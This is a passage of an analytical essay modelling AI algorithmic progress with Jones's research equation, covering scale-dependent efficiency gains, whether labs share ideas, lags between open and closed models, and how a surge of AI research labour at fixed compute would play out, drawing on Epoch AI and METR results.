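| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

With the ceiling, capability rises a hundredfold and then stops. If the lab later raises T tenfold, capability rises another hundredfold, because the larger runs can use algorithms the lab already had. An outsider who calculated C/T before and after that expansion would conclude that algorithms had improved tenfold, even if the researchers had done nothing.

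The ceiling matters sooner for a lab that starts closer to it. If the illustrative lab (s = 1/3, λ = β = 0.6) freezes its compute and keeps tripling its labour, A takes about eight years to grow a hundredfold, so a lab that starts a hundredfold below the ceiling in the table would take that long to reach it. If A already equals T, progress stops at once. Labs may well be near the ceiling, since they gain nothing from algorithms their runs can't use. But A and T have no common unit, so the ceiling's position is an assumption, and writing min(A, 1,000 × T) would raise it a thousandfold.

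The ceiling also invalidates a shortcut that Cunningham and colleagues use in their main calculation. If A and T matter only through their product, 1% more algorithmic efficiency raises capability as much as 1% more training compute, which is easier to measure. Above the ceiling, 1% more training compute raises capability by 2%, and 1% more algorithmic efficiency does not raise it. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the shortcut fails if progress favours large runs.

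The ceiling on T would also matter for policy. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10^24 operations. The proposal would also restrict algorithmic research, because the compute needed for a given capability has been falling about threefold a year. With the ceiling, that fall would stop when T reached the square root of C. A cap on training runs would then limit capability with little need to restrict research.

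Cunningham and colleagues go too far in saying that Gundlach and colleagues "show conclusively" that C = A × T is wrong. The claim that most progress favoured large runs relies on extrapolating far beyond the sizes tested. The experiments also give no evidence of a hard ceiling, which Cunningham and colleagues offer only as an extreme case.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, describes a milder alternative. In its main model, capability is a straight-line function of the logarithm of training compute. Algorithmic progress shifts the line upwards, so a given improvement is equivalent to the same multiple of compute at every scale. Progress could instead make the line steeper. Suppose an improvement makes it 10% steeper, and the old and new lines cross at 10^15 operations. The improvement is equivalent to doubling compute at 10^18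 operations and multiplying it by eight at 10^24. A lab with fixed compute would still benefit from research, though less than a lab with more compute. Testing this requires models trained at very different scales with equally advanced methods, and the paper leaves that test for future work.

### Correcting the returns to research

If larger training runs produced part of the measured growth in efficiency, λ/β is too high for a lab whose runs have stopped growing. To see by how much, split measured efficiency into two parts:

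A = B × T^κ

B is the part that research improves. The exponent κ is the percentage rise in measured efficiency from 1% more training compute with the same methods. In growth rates, this becomes

g_A = g_B + κ g_T

Dividing g_A by the growth of research effort, g_R, credits researchers with both terms. When training compute is fixed, only g_B remains, so the returns to research are g_B/g_R.

Forethought's two doubling times, 7 months with growing runs and 13 months with runs held at 10^18 operations, give a rough size for the correction. They are continuous growth rates of 1.19 and 0.64 a year. If effort triples every year, a rate of 1.10, then

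r = 1.19 / 1.10 = 1.08 with growing runs

r = 0.64 / 1.10 = 0.58 with runs held at 10^18 operations

The correction reduces r by nearly half. A different estimate of effort growth would change both values but not their ratio. The table also includes two rates that Cunningham and colleagues take from an earlier version of the same experiments.

| Measure of efficiency growth | Growth per year | r | φ if λ = 0.6 |
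|---|---|---|---|
| Runs growing as they did (7-month doubling) | 3.3-fold | 1.08 | 0.45 |
| Runs held at 10^18 operations (13-month doubling) | 1.9-fold | 0.58 | −0.03 |
| Frontier scale, from Cunningham and colleagues | 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Small scale, from Cunningham and colleagues | 1.5-fold | 0.37 | −0.63 |

With λ at 0.6, the correction moves φ from 0.45 to about zero, so past ideas no longer help researchers find new ones. Gundlach and colleagues think that algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold at 10^16 operations over the whole period, less than the 32-fold gain from a decade of Moore's law.

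The estimate of 0.58 could still be too high, because it depends mostly on the switch to Transformers. If nothing comparable happens again, r would be about 0.15, based on the scale-independent improvements alone (2.6-fold in six years).

The 0.58 could also be too low, because 10^18 operations is tiny by current standards. On the same extrapolated curves, a lab that had been training since 2017 at the size of 2025's largest runs would have gained as much efficiency as the labs that grew to that size, and its r would be 1.08. Most of the gain would have come in two jumps, from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. The 0.58 therefore applies only to a lab stuck at a small size. What matters for a lab stuck at today's frontier is how much this year's methods beat last year's at frontier scale, which outsiders can't measure.

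The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Whitfill and Wu note that some algorithms probably get worse as training compute grows, since a method that suits GPT-2 might be bad for GPT-4. Researchers at a growing lab would then spend part of their effort replacing methods that no longer work, and measured progress would not reflect that effort. This would make κ negative and r at fixed compute higher than the value estimated from the record. Data filtering may behave this way, but the evidence for other methods mostly points to a positive κ.

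### Larger runs as a way to find ideas

Training compute may also affect which ideas researchers find. Forethought describes scale-dependent ideas as a series of pools. Each pool becomes available when training runs are large enough for its ideas to matter, and researchers then gradually use it up.

Ideas whose gains grow with scale are easier to notice in larger runs. A new method has to beat an old one that people have spent years tuning, so a poor first implementation can hide a small advantage but is less likely to hide a large one. Forethought imagines a world that had not discovered the Transformer by 2026. Even a very bad implementation might then be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, and researchers would still notice. Greater scale can therefore make up for weaker research taste. It also makes some ideas worth testing for the first time, since a method that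 saves a factor of 3 today might save a factor of 100 in much larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues likewise conclude that limits on compute would hinder both the discovery and the use of better methods.

One way to put this into Jones's equation is to let the pool grow with training compute, so that depletion depends on how much of the pool researchers have used:

(dA/dt)/A = δ R^λ (A / T^κ)^(−β)

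Growth is steady when β(g_A − κ g_T) = λ g_R, which gives

g_A = (λ/β) g_R + κ g_T

Steady growth looks the same whether larger training runs reveal new ideas or make existing methods work better. In the illustrative case, with κ at 1/3 and training compute also tripling each year, efficiency grows 4.3-fold a year. Someone who ignored training compute would estimate r as 1.33 instead of 1.

Once training runs stop growing, the two explanations imply different growth paths. If the lab's labour and experiment compute keep tripling, growth falls to threefold a year in both cases, but at different speeds. It falls immediately if old methods were giving larger gains. If larger runs were revealing ideas, the extra growth fades with a half-life of about 13 months, because researchers are still finding ideas that earlier runs unlocked.

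In the version of the equation with frontier-sized experiments, larger training runs slow research because each test uses more compute. Here they also speed it up by enlarging the pool. In the illustrative case, doubling training compute while holding experiment compute fixed cuts the flow of ideas by 24% through the first effect and raises it by 15% through the second, for a net fall of about 13%. Other values could easily turn this into a net rise, and nobody has measured κ at an AI lab.

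### Whether labs would find other ideas under fixed compute

Cunningham and colleagues point out that labs may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were scaling up. Researchers had little reason to look for methods that needed far more compute than anyone had, and they could not have tested them. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that the direction of research depends on which inputs are scarce or plentiful. A lab with a long-term limit on compute, or an AI system told to improve itself on a fixed number of chips, might instead look for methods that get more out of small runs. Academic groups already do this to some extent. If this reply is right, progress at small scale has been slow partly because the best-funded researchers chose to look for methods that suit large runs.

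Jones's equation limits how much such a change of direction can achieve. Suppose a lab had put a tenth of its effort into methods that help small runs, and now moves all of its effort there. With λ at 0.6, those ideas arrive four times as fast at first. But effort rises only once, so the growth rate gradually returns to where it was. With λ/β at 1, the lab eventually becomes ten times as efficient at small runs as it would otherwise have been, a gain of a little over three doublings. Growth would stay faster only if ideas for small runs deplete more slowly than the past record suggests.

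An older debate is about how much researchers can improve efficiency with fixed data and hardware. One school of thought, which Byrnes loosely associates with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, expects machine-learning researchers to get close to the best possible efficiency quickly. Christiano wrote in 2018 that 20 good graduate students from 1990, with a big budget and the non-AI technology of 2017, could plausibly get near the state of the art in three years. Others expect researchers to need many thousands of person-years to find improvements that together raise efficiency by orders of magnitude. Byrnes thinks the history of language models fits the first view better, though he doesn't consider it strong evidence and makes an exception for new paradigms. If he is right, a lab with fixed compute would soon run out of ways to improve its small runs.

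Forethought raises a different possibility, that larger training runs will open pools of ideas unlike any before them. With runs of 10^32 operations, researchers might find many algorithms that were out of reach at 10^27. So although scale dependence lowers estimates of past progress at fixed compute, it also weakens the case for assuming that progress at a much larger fixed scale would be as slow. Forethought's arguments for richer pools at larger scale are mostly analogies. For example, the human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain, yet people can do many calculations that no other primate can. This comparison doesn't show how many ideas a larger pool would hold.

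### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Cunningham and colleagues ask for estimates of algorithmic efficiency at several scales. A lab could produce these by training models with last year's and this year's methods at, say, five sizes. If the gain is the same at every size, C = A × T is a good approximation and λ/β needs little correction. If the gain rises with size, the results would give an estimate of how strongly progress depends on scale. If there is a hard ceiling, there would be no gain at small sizes and a large gain above some threshold.

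The compute needed to match old models is also a test of the ceiling, since it must eventually stop falling if the ceiling exists. For GPT-2, it has fallen 700-fold since 2019, which implies that any ceiling at that level of capability was a long way off in 2019.

The best evidence for the claim that larger runs reveal ideas would be the compute researchers used to make each discovery. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how many past innovations researchers could have developed under various caps on compute. It finds that about half needed very little compute, which counts against the idea that most discoveries have to wait for huge runs. Caps could still have prevented labs from adopting ideas whose value became clear only at scale.

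Directed technical change predicts that efficiency at small sizes will improve faster after a lab's compute stops growing, even with the same research effort. No frontier lab's compute has been frozen long enough to test this. The nearest public case is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small version of GPT-2 to a fixed score as quickly as possible. It has been running since May 2024, and a commenter on Byrnes's post reports that gains from new records shrank after about the twelfth. This suggests that easy gains run out even when people concentrate on one small run, but the contest measures time, so faster chip code counts as much as a better learning method.

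If larger training runs have richer pools of methods to draw on, progress at a fixed size would be faster each time the largest runs reached a new range. That progress would have to be measured at the new size, since the newly available methods might not help smaller runs at all. The comparison would also have to account for growth in research effort, including AI labour, which has been rising alongside training compute.

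## Choosing between a shared stock of ideas and one held by each lab

The equations so far have one stock of ideas, A, and one measure of effort, R, which could describe either a single lab or the whole field. Ideas are nonrival, so any number of labs could use a new training method at once. But if a lab keeps the method secret, only its own researchers can build on it.

### Three equations

If labs publish their methods, leak them, or can infer them from one another's models, everyone works from the same stock and everyone's effort adds to it:

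dA/dt = δ (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_n)^λ A^φ

Here R_i is the effort of lab i, and n is the number of labs. If labs keep their methods secret, each lab has its own stock, which grows only through its own effort:

dA_i/dt = δ R_i^λ A_i^φ

A mixed version distinguishes the ideas a lab has found from the ideas it can use. If N_i is the stock that lab i found by itself, then

A_i(t) = N_i(t) + θ × (the sum of N_j(t − τ) over all other labs j)

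dN_i/dt = δ R_i^λ A_i^φ

The lag τ is the time a rival's idea takes to reach the lab, and θ is the share of rivals' ideas that arrive and are new to the lab. The mixed version becomes the equation for secretive labs when θ is 0, and all labs share one stock when θ is 1 and there is no lag.

If every lab's effort grows at the same rate, all three versions have the same steady rate of progress, (λ/β) g_R. Sharing ideas raises the level of efficiency without changing this rate. For example, if five equal labs have the illustrative values (λ = β = 0.6, effort tripling each year) and every idea reaches the other labs after four months, each lab is about nine times as efficient as it would be alone, which is equivalent to two years of progress.

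### Which models use which

Whitfill and Wu give each lab its own efficiency A, labour and research compute, with no term for rivals' ideas. This suits their question, because the number of AI researchers a lab can run depends on its own algorithms and chips. Their estimates of σ don't depend on this choice, because A drops out of the regression.

Most forecasts use one shared stock of ideas. GATE has a single level of software efficiency, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* has a single level of technology for the whole economy, with λ at 3/4 and β at 2.4. Over the decade it forecasts, a delay of a few months before an idea spreads makes little difference. Cunningham and colleagues also use a single stock, A, but economic output in their model can stand for either a country's GDP or one AI company's revenue, so a reader could apply the model to one lab.

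### Whose effort goes in the denominator

Returns to research, r, are efficiency growth divided by effort growth. If efficiency triples each year, r is 1 for a lab whose effort also triples, but 1.6 for a field whose effort only doubles. Published estimates for language models are also higher for the field than for a single lab. Ho and Whitfill get 1.89 using the field's papers to measure effort, while their figures for OpenAI's staff and compute give 0.95. Part of that gap arises because papers leave out compute.

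A lab can't grow faster than its field forever. If its research effort triples each year while the field's doubles, its share of all research rises by half each year, and a lab that starts with a tenth would account for all of the field's research within six years. On a steady growth path, both would grow at the same rate, and the choice of denominator wouldn't matter. The choice matters for the recent past because the leading labs have been growing much faster than the wider research sector.

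The numerator and denominator should therefore describe the same group. Cunningham and colleagues take efficiency growth from models by many developers, staff growth from individual labs, and compute growth from the world's stock of chips, so their r of 1 doesn't strictly describe either a single lab or the whole field. Using one lab's efficiency record wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a lab that copies heavily from other labs can improve quickly with little growth in its own effort, which would look like very high returns.

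### A surge in one lab

The choice also affects forecasts of what happens if one lab gets far more research labour than its rivals. Suppose a lab that does a fifth of the field's research gets 30 times the labour. Under Cobb-Douglas with s at 1/3, its own effort rises 3.1-fold, but the field's total effort rises only 1.42-fold (0.8 + 0.2 × 3.1).

The table shows how much faster the lab's efficiency would grow immediately afterwards, assuming five labs of equal size at the start.

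| Stock of ideas | Initial rise in the lab's growth rate |
|---|---|
| Own stock only | 97% |
| Mixed, a quarter of rivals' ideas arrive after 4 months | 57% |
| Mixed, all of rivals' ideas arrive after 4 months | 26% |
| One shared stock | 23% |

In the mixed cases, the surge speeds up only the lab's own discoveries, while its rivals keep finding ideas at the old pace. If every lab had the same surge at once, the shared stock would also grow 97% faster. A forecaster who uses a shared stock therefore has to decide whether one lab or all of them would have the extra labour.

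### How far apart the models are

The delay before one group's models match another's is the most direct public evidence on how fast labs catch up. In May 2026 Epoch AI compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed ones. For each day from January, it took the best open model and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model's estimated score had to be strictly higher. Epoch AI had previously found a three-month lag for the period from 2023 to October 2025. Separately, it found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

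If a four-month lead came entirely from better algorithms, and efficiency triples each year, the leading lab would be 3^(4/12), or 1.44, times as efficient as the lab behind it. If efficiency instead rose tenfold each year, it would be 2.2 times as efficient.

But a lab can also lag in capability because it has less compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Suppose the leaders' training compute grows fourfold a year and their efficiency threefold, so the product of the two grows twelvefold. A follower with equally good algorithms and a tenth of the training compute would then be about 11 months behind. If it also had a tenth of the research effort and learned nothing from other labs, it would be 22 months behind when r is 1.

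The measured lags are much shorter than 22 months, which is good evidence against completely separate stocks. They are also shorter than 11 months, so either something besides shared ideas must be helping the followers, or their training runs must be closer in size than the spending figures suggest. For example, Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, came within two points of OpenAI's GPT-5 on Epoch AI's capability index less than six months after GPT-5's release. Its estimated training compute was about one eleventh of GPT-5's, although Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Threefold yearly software progress would have cut the compute needed by only a factor of 1.7 in that time.

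Epoch AI gives two reasons why its four-month estimate may be too short. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers aim more at public ones, and leading labs don't always release their best models. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports, for example, that when OpenAI launched GPT-5, it already had another model that had performed at gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition but would not be released for months.

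The leading American labs are too close together to rank reliably. In Epoch AI's table, the best models that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic released between mid-February and mid-April 2026 all score between 155 and 158, with uncertainty ranges about ten points wide. A shared stock of ideas would produce this pattern, but so would separate stocks at labs with similar budgets.

### Shared progress and "secret sauce"

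Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate compute from ideas, and the field's ideas from each developer's. They collected 809 models released between late 2022 and March 2025 and fitted

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 log10(compute) + period + developer + remainder

where y is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The period term is the same for all models released around the same time, and the developer term is the same for all of one developer's models. Dividing either by 0.79 converts it into powers of ten of compute. The term for the latest period is 0.69, so shared progress since the earliest period was worth 10^(0.69/0.79), or 7.5 times the compute.

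Efficiency also differed between developers. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. At the frontier, however, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. Mertens and colleagues conclude that a meaningful part of efficiency gains is proprietary, and that ideas may spread more slowly than people often assume.

These results are the best evidence for a mixed equation, but they are weakest for OpenAI and Anthropic, the labs that matter most here. Their estimated advantages over small developers are about tenfold and ninefold, with errors so large that the true advantages could be zero. Microsoft and Nvidia have the clearest advantages, and weak evidence suggests that developers of smaller models are more efficient in general. The developer term also includes the effects of good data and of using stronger models as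 teachers, which are not ideas in the sense of Jones's equation.

The period term is similarly ambiguous, because a gain counts as shared if most developers had it at about the same time, whether they copied it or each found it independently. The sample also excludes reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Labs have closely guarded the methods behind these models.

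### How ideas travel

Labs used to publish many important results. DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling rule in 2022, though according to Buck and Anders in *How useful is the information you get*, people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew it. Cunningham and colleagues note that the equivalent rules for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished. Chinese labs still publish useful methods, and the large American labs read them, so knowledge also flows from labs with little compute to labs with a lot. Published papers show what everyone could know, but not how much the labs are withholding.

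Some ideas pass between labs through people. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, points out that a model's parameters can sit on a guarded server, while insights are spread across code, documents and staff. A brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal some of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in *Situational Awareness*, claiming that a spy need only go to a San Francisco party to pick them up. Researchers also take ideas with them when they change jobs, though these moves are uneven. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. This gap probably draws researchers towards the labs with the most compute.

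Leaks are hard to convert into a value for τ or θ. Buck and Anders, who write for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guess that working inside a frontier lab is about as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future. But their guess applies to a well-connected outsider and covers information useful for safety, much of which has nothing to do with training efficiency. Engineers who hear about a method also still have to make it work.

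Rivals can sometimes reproduce an advance with little information about it. After DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team that knew only its broad design built a similar system within seven months. It scored about 80% on a standard measure, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Several labs also produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI suggests that knowing something is possible may itself persuade rivals to put a lot of effort into it.

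The o1 case also shows why the starting date of a lag matters. OpenAI had been working on the method since at least November 2023 and released the model in September 2024. A lag measured from the release leaves out at least ten months when OpenAI's researchers could build on the idea and others could not.

Even if ideas leaked perfectly, a follower would still lag because it would need to launch a new training run, which Epoch AI says might take three months. A measured lag of four months is therefore consistent with followers learning most of what they need as soon as a rival releases a model. But MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hasn't removed their need to find out what works.

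Distillation, in the loose sense of training one model (the student) on another's output, complicates all these measurements. Epoch AI's author thinks it can reduce compute several-fold, though the evidence is patchy, and doubts that it can close a tenfold gap. It needs little data: about 4 billion tokens (units of text) were enough to transfer much of the ability of DeepSeek's R1. Smaller students benefit less. R1 scored 80% on a mathematics exam, a student almost as large scored 73%, and one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 29%.

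Distillation transfers a leader's abilities to a follower and raises the follower's measured efficiency, but the follower's researchers don't learn how the leader trained its model, so they are no better able to find the next idea. Buck and Anders similarly argue that the capability gap understates how far behind the open labs' algorithms are. Open models have still improved. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged in August that the newest ones could do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth in revenue.

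### Duplicated work

When labs keep secrets, several of them may run the same experiments. Economists would usually represent this duplication with a lower λ, but how much lower depends on how the field grows.

If five equal labs work in secret and all find the same ideas, the field's best methods improve only as fast as one lab's, and each lab has a fifth of the effort. With λ at 0.6, new ideas then arrive at 5^(−0.6), or 38%, of the rate in the shared equation. If the labs instead shared everything and never overlapped, ideas would arrive at 5^0.4, or 1.9, times that rate. The shared equation gives a lower rate than this because it adds up all effort before applying λ, which assumes that people in different labs slow each other down as much as colleagues do.

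If the number of labs stays at five, duplication lowers δ by a constant factor and doesn't change λ. But if effort grows partly because new secretive labs enter, each doubling of effort speeds up progress less than it would with a fixed number of labs. For example, if the number of labs doubles whenever total effort quadruples, and all of them find the same ideas, λ for the field falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and r falls from 1 to 0.5. If research became concentrated in fewer labs, λ and r would rise instead.

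Nobody has measured how much the labs' work overlaps. The Chinchilla rule is a plausible example of overlap, since at least three labs knew it before anyone published, but some of them may have heard about it through gossip. A lab could roughly estimate the overlap by checking what fraction of the results its rivals publish it had already found but not published, though this would miss anything the rivals never publish.

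Less secrecy might also mean less research, because a lab would have less reason to pay for experiments if rivals could copy every discovery. A forecast that compares an open field with a secretive one should therefore let R change as well as λ.

### Matching the choice to the forecast

A shared stock is a reasonable choice for forecasts spanning several years in which all the leading labs grow together, because ideas spread within months and the lag hardly matters. For the first few months after one lab gains a large advantage in research labour, a separate stock is more accurate. The mixed equation covers the time between, but its θ and τ are guesses, so a modeller should report results for several values.

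Those parameters may also change when they matter most. A four-month lead gives a larger advantage when progress is faster. It amounts to a factor of 1.44 in efficiency if efficiency triples each year, and 2.1 if it grows ninefold. Buck and Anders expect insiders' information advantage to shrink in the near term, because competition pushes labs to release models quickly. But they think it could become much larger if AI systems start to speed up one company's research. A lab confident of its lead would feel less pressure to release its models, and if it withheld them, its rivals would have nothing to distil or reverse-engineer.

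## Working out a surge of research labour at fixed compute

A lab that suddenly gets far more research labour makes faster progress at first, but Jones's equation implies that the extra speed fades as the lab uses up the easier ideas. We can work out how quickly it fades by supposing that AI gives the illustrative lab (s = 1/3, λ = β = 0.6, labour and experiment compute both tripling each year) a one-time boost, with thirty times as much research labour overnight and no extra chips. The size of the boost doesn't depend on how good the lab's software becomes, so there is no feedback loop yet.

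Under Cobb-Douglas, the surge in labour raises research effort 3.1-fold and makes progress 1.97 times as fast, as in the example of one lab pulling ahead of its rivals. The growth rate of efficiency rises from 1.10 to 2.17, which would multiply efficiency by 8.7 in a year if it lasted.

### If the inputs then stay constant

Suppose first that labour and compute both stop growing after the surge. The growth rate g then changes only because A is rising, and depletion makes it fall at the rate βg:

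dg/dt = −β g²

The equation is easier to solve for 1/g, the time A takes to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7). Dividing both sides by −g² gives

d(1/g)/dt = β

In the illustrative case, this time lengthens by 0.6 years every year. If g0 is the growth rate just after the surge, then

g(t) = g0 / (1 + β g0 t)

The surge made progress 1.97 times as fast, so the rate returns to its old value when 1 + β g0 t equals 1.97. With β at 0.6 and g0 at 2.17, that takes 0.75 years. Efficiency grows 3.1-fold in that time, compared with 2.3-fold if the surge had not happened and the inputs had kept tripling.

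A larger gift doesn't buy much more time. If m is the initial speed-up and g_old the rate before the surge, the time until the rate is back at g_old is

t = (1 − 1/m) / (β g_old)

However large m is, t can't exceed 1/(β g_old), which is 18 months here. t is also not very sensitive to λ and β if their ratio stays at 1. With both at 0.2, the surge makes progress only 1.25 times as fast, and the rate takes 11 months to return to its old value. With both at 1, progress is 3.1 times as fast and the rate returns in 7 months.

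### If the inputs start growing again

Now suppose that after the surge both inputs resume tripling every year, with labour starting from its new, higher level. Effort then grows at its old rate, so the steady-state formula gives the old rate of progress. But effort is 3.1 times as high at every later date as it would otherwise have been, and on the steady path A is proportional to R^(λ/β). The lab's efficiency therefore ends up higher by a factor of

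30^(sλ/β) = 3.1

This is about one year of progress. The lab gains it gradually, and after one year the lab is 1.9 times as efficient as it would have been without the surge, or seven months ahead.

| Years after the surge | Rate of progress, inputs constant (old rate = 1) | Rate of progress, inputs tripling (old rate = 1) | Total growth of A, inputs constant | Total growth of A, inputs tripling | Total growth of A, inputs tripling without a surge |
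|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.97 | 1.97 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 1.34 | 4.0-fold | 5.7-fold | 3-fold |
| 2 | 0.55 | 1.15 | 8.5-fold | 22-fold | 9-fold |
| 5 | 0.26 | 1.02 | 29-fold | 730-fold | 243-fold |

After about 22 months, a lab that gets the surge of research labour and then freezes its inputs falls behind a lab that got no surge and kept growing its inputs.

### How much the gift is worth under other assumptions

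The size of the gain depends heavily on how labour and compute combine. The next table assumes that the inputs resume tripling after the surge.

| Version | Rise in effort | Initial rise in the rate of progress | Eventual gain in A | Equivalent progress at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour only | 30-fold | 7.7-fold | 30-fold | 3.1 years |
| CES, σ = 2 | 6.2-fold | 3.0-fold | 6.2-fold | 20 months |
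| Cobb-Douglas | 3.1-fold | 2.0-fold | 3.1-fold | 12 months |
| CES, σ = 0.5 | 1.5-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.5-fold | 4 months |

We would expect the surge of research labour to produce three years of progress if we leave compute out of the equation, but four months if we assume compute is hard to replace.

The speed-up also depends on whether the extra labour comes from more researchers or faster ones. Forethought applies the duplication parameter λ only to researchers working in parallel, since one researcher who thinks thirty times as fast doesn't duplicate anyone's work. With a labour exponent of 0.5 and λ at 0.6, thirty times as many researchers speed up progress 2.8-fold, while thirty times the thinking speed gives 5.5-fold. With the illustrative values, faster thinking would speed up progress 3.1-fold, compared with twofold for more researchers, and the eventual gain would be worth about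 21 months instead of 12.

Forethought's median β is only 0.25, so in its model ideas run out more slowly. Thirty times as many researchers would then eventually raise the level of software 59-fold. That sounds like far more than 3.1-fold, but Forethought also assumes that software was already doubling every three months, so the gift is worth about 18 months of progress. (Forethought's own simulations include the feedback from better software, so this isn't its forecast.)

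### What would change long-run growth

Abundant labour raises the level of A, but it changes the long-run growth rate only if labour keeps growing faster than before. When compute is fixed, labour has to provide all the growth in effort, so it must grow very fast. In the illustrative case, the lab would have to multiply its labour by 27 every year to keep its efficiency tripling, and by about 670 to sustain the doubled pace of the surge's first day.

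### AI agents on a fixed problem

Putting an AI agent to work on one well-defined problem is a small version of the surge, because it adds research labour while the problem and the hardware stay the same. METR (2026) did this in July 2026 with the NanoGPT speedrun, whose entrants all use the same eight chips. They have cut the time for training a small model from 45 minutes to under two.

METR wanted to estimate what it calls the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent stops being better value than a human. It first estimated the cost of human progress. Two leading contributors recalled spending 142 hours on six improvements that together cut the time by 9.8%. METR also used an AI model to estimate the effort behind each entry, and raised those estimates because they were lower than the contributors' reports. Both methods suggested roughly 16 hours for each 1% improvement, or about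 $2,500 at $150 an hour.

METR then ran six agents from the March 2026 record for up to five days, spending up to $10,000 on each. When METR retested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, their apparent gains turned out to be noise. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300, with Claude Opus 4.8 the highest and GPT-5.5 second at $2,300.

The horizon is the point where a human would have done as much with the same money. An agent may keep improving past its horizon, but the best agents improved little. Opus 4.8's horizon implies a gain of about 1.3% by $3,300, and METR put its final gain at about 1.5%. The rest of its budget added about 0.2%, while the same money spent on human labour would have added more than 2%. GPT-5.5 had gained about 0.9% by $2,300 and finished at about 1%. METR describes the newer agents' gains as rising roughly with the logarithm of spending into the thousands of dollars,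 so each extra dollar added less than the one before.

This looks like the depletion in Jones's equation, but the human contributors' results don't show it. As training time fell from about 3 minutes to 1.5 minutes, the labour needed for each further 1% improvement stayed about the same. Speed doubled over that range, so 2^β was about 1 and β was about zero. If β were zero, the effect of a surge of labour would never fade, because g(t) would stay at g0.

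METR doubts that the stability would hold over a wider range, and there are also good reasons to doubt the measurement. With β at 0.6, each 1% gain should have taken about 50% more labour after the doubling. The AI judge's estimates would have shown this rise if they followed real effort, but they match the contributors' own reports only weakly. The judge put one 40-hour improvement at about seven hours. The earliest gains were also far cheaper, at around $200 for each 1%, though METR attributes this to early contributors mostly importing known techniques. Contributors said that ideas were getting scarcer while their tools and intuitions improved, so φ may combine two large effects that nearly cancel.

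A better explanation for the agents' results is that they quickly exhaust the kinds of improvement they can find. METR calls this the apple-picking model. Agents pick the apples they can easily reach, and running the same agent again doesn't help because the remaining apples are higher up. Most of the agents' changes were small adjustments to settings, which the contest's maintainer described as "mostly fiddling with knobs", although he praised GPT-5.5 for a faster way of loading data. If this model is right, the gains from a surge of AI labour would fade sooner than Jones's equation implies, since that equation lets any researcher work on any remaining idea. But a more capable model could find improvements that these agents can't.

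The agents may also have been at a disadvantage. METR (2026) reported in April that AI agents were credited with four recent records. At least one of these came before the starting point, so agents had already made some of the improvements within their reach. The agents also had constant access to 32 chips and spent 70–90% of their budgets on experiments, probably wastefully. METR expects a better set-up to make the same gains cheaper but doubts that it would make them larger. The human contributors had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 each on chips across all their records, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." That fits the labour-only equation better than any version with a compute bottleneck. However, the contest's training runs take minutes, and frontier labs work at a far larger scale.

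The horizons are sensitive to the assumed cost of human progress. If each 1% costs humans $1,000 instead of $2,500, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120. At $10,000, it rises to $14,400. Six runs on one narrow task also can't show what newer models would do. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* lists Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 among the models missing from the study, and notes that Opus 5 scored 30.2% on a test of exploring unfamiliar environments, compared with 1.5% for Opus 4.8. The study also leaves out people working with AI, which is how labs normally work. METR thinks such teams should do better than either people or AI alone if people choose well when to use the agent, but some of its earlier work found that they did worse than people without AI.

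### Heavy AI use at Anthropic

Anthropic's staff use AI heavily, so the company's rate of progress is a more direct test. In July 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration" of research, and that the model was not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers.

The equation predicts something like this even without depletion, because AI has so far multiplied labour by much less than thirty. Cunningham and colleagues cite self-reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times from a METR survey of technical workers and about four times from Anthropic's staff, which they consider very likely too high. With the illustrative values, even a fourfold gain speeds up progress by only 32% and eventually adds about five months of progress.

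These figures could be too low as well as too high. Anthropic's contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI, and Thomas Kwa, writing for METR, argues this implies that individual researchers gain more than twofold from coding agents alone.

AI labour also arrives gradually, and Forethought notes that weaker systems may make the easy gains before stronger ones appear. If a thirtyfold rise in labour came evenly over two years, the illustrative lab's progress would peak at 1.4 times its old rate instead of 1.97 times, although the eventual gain in A would be the same.

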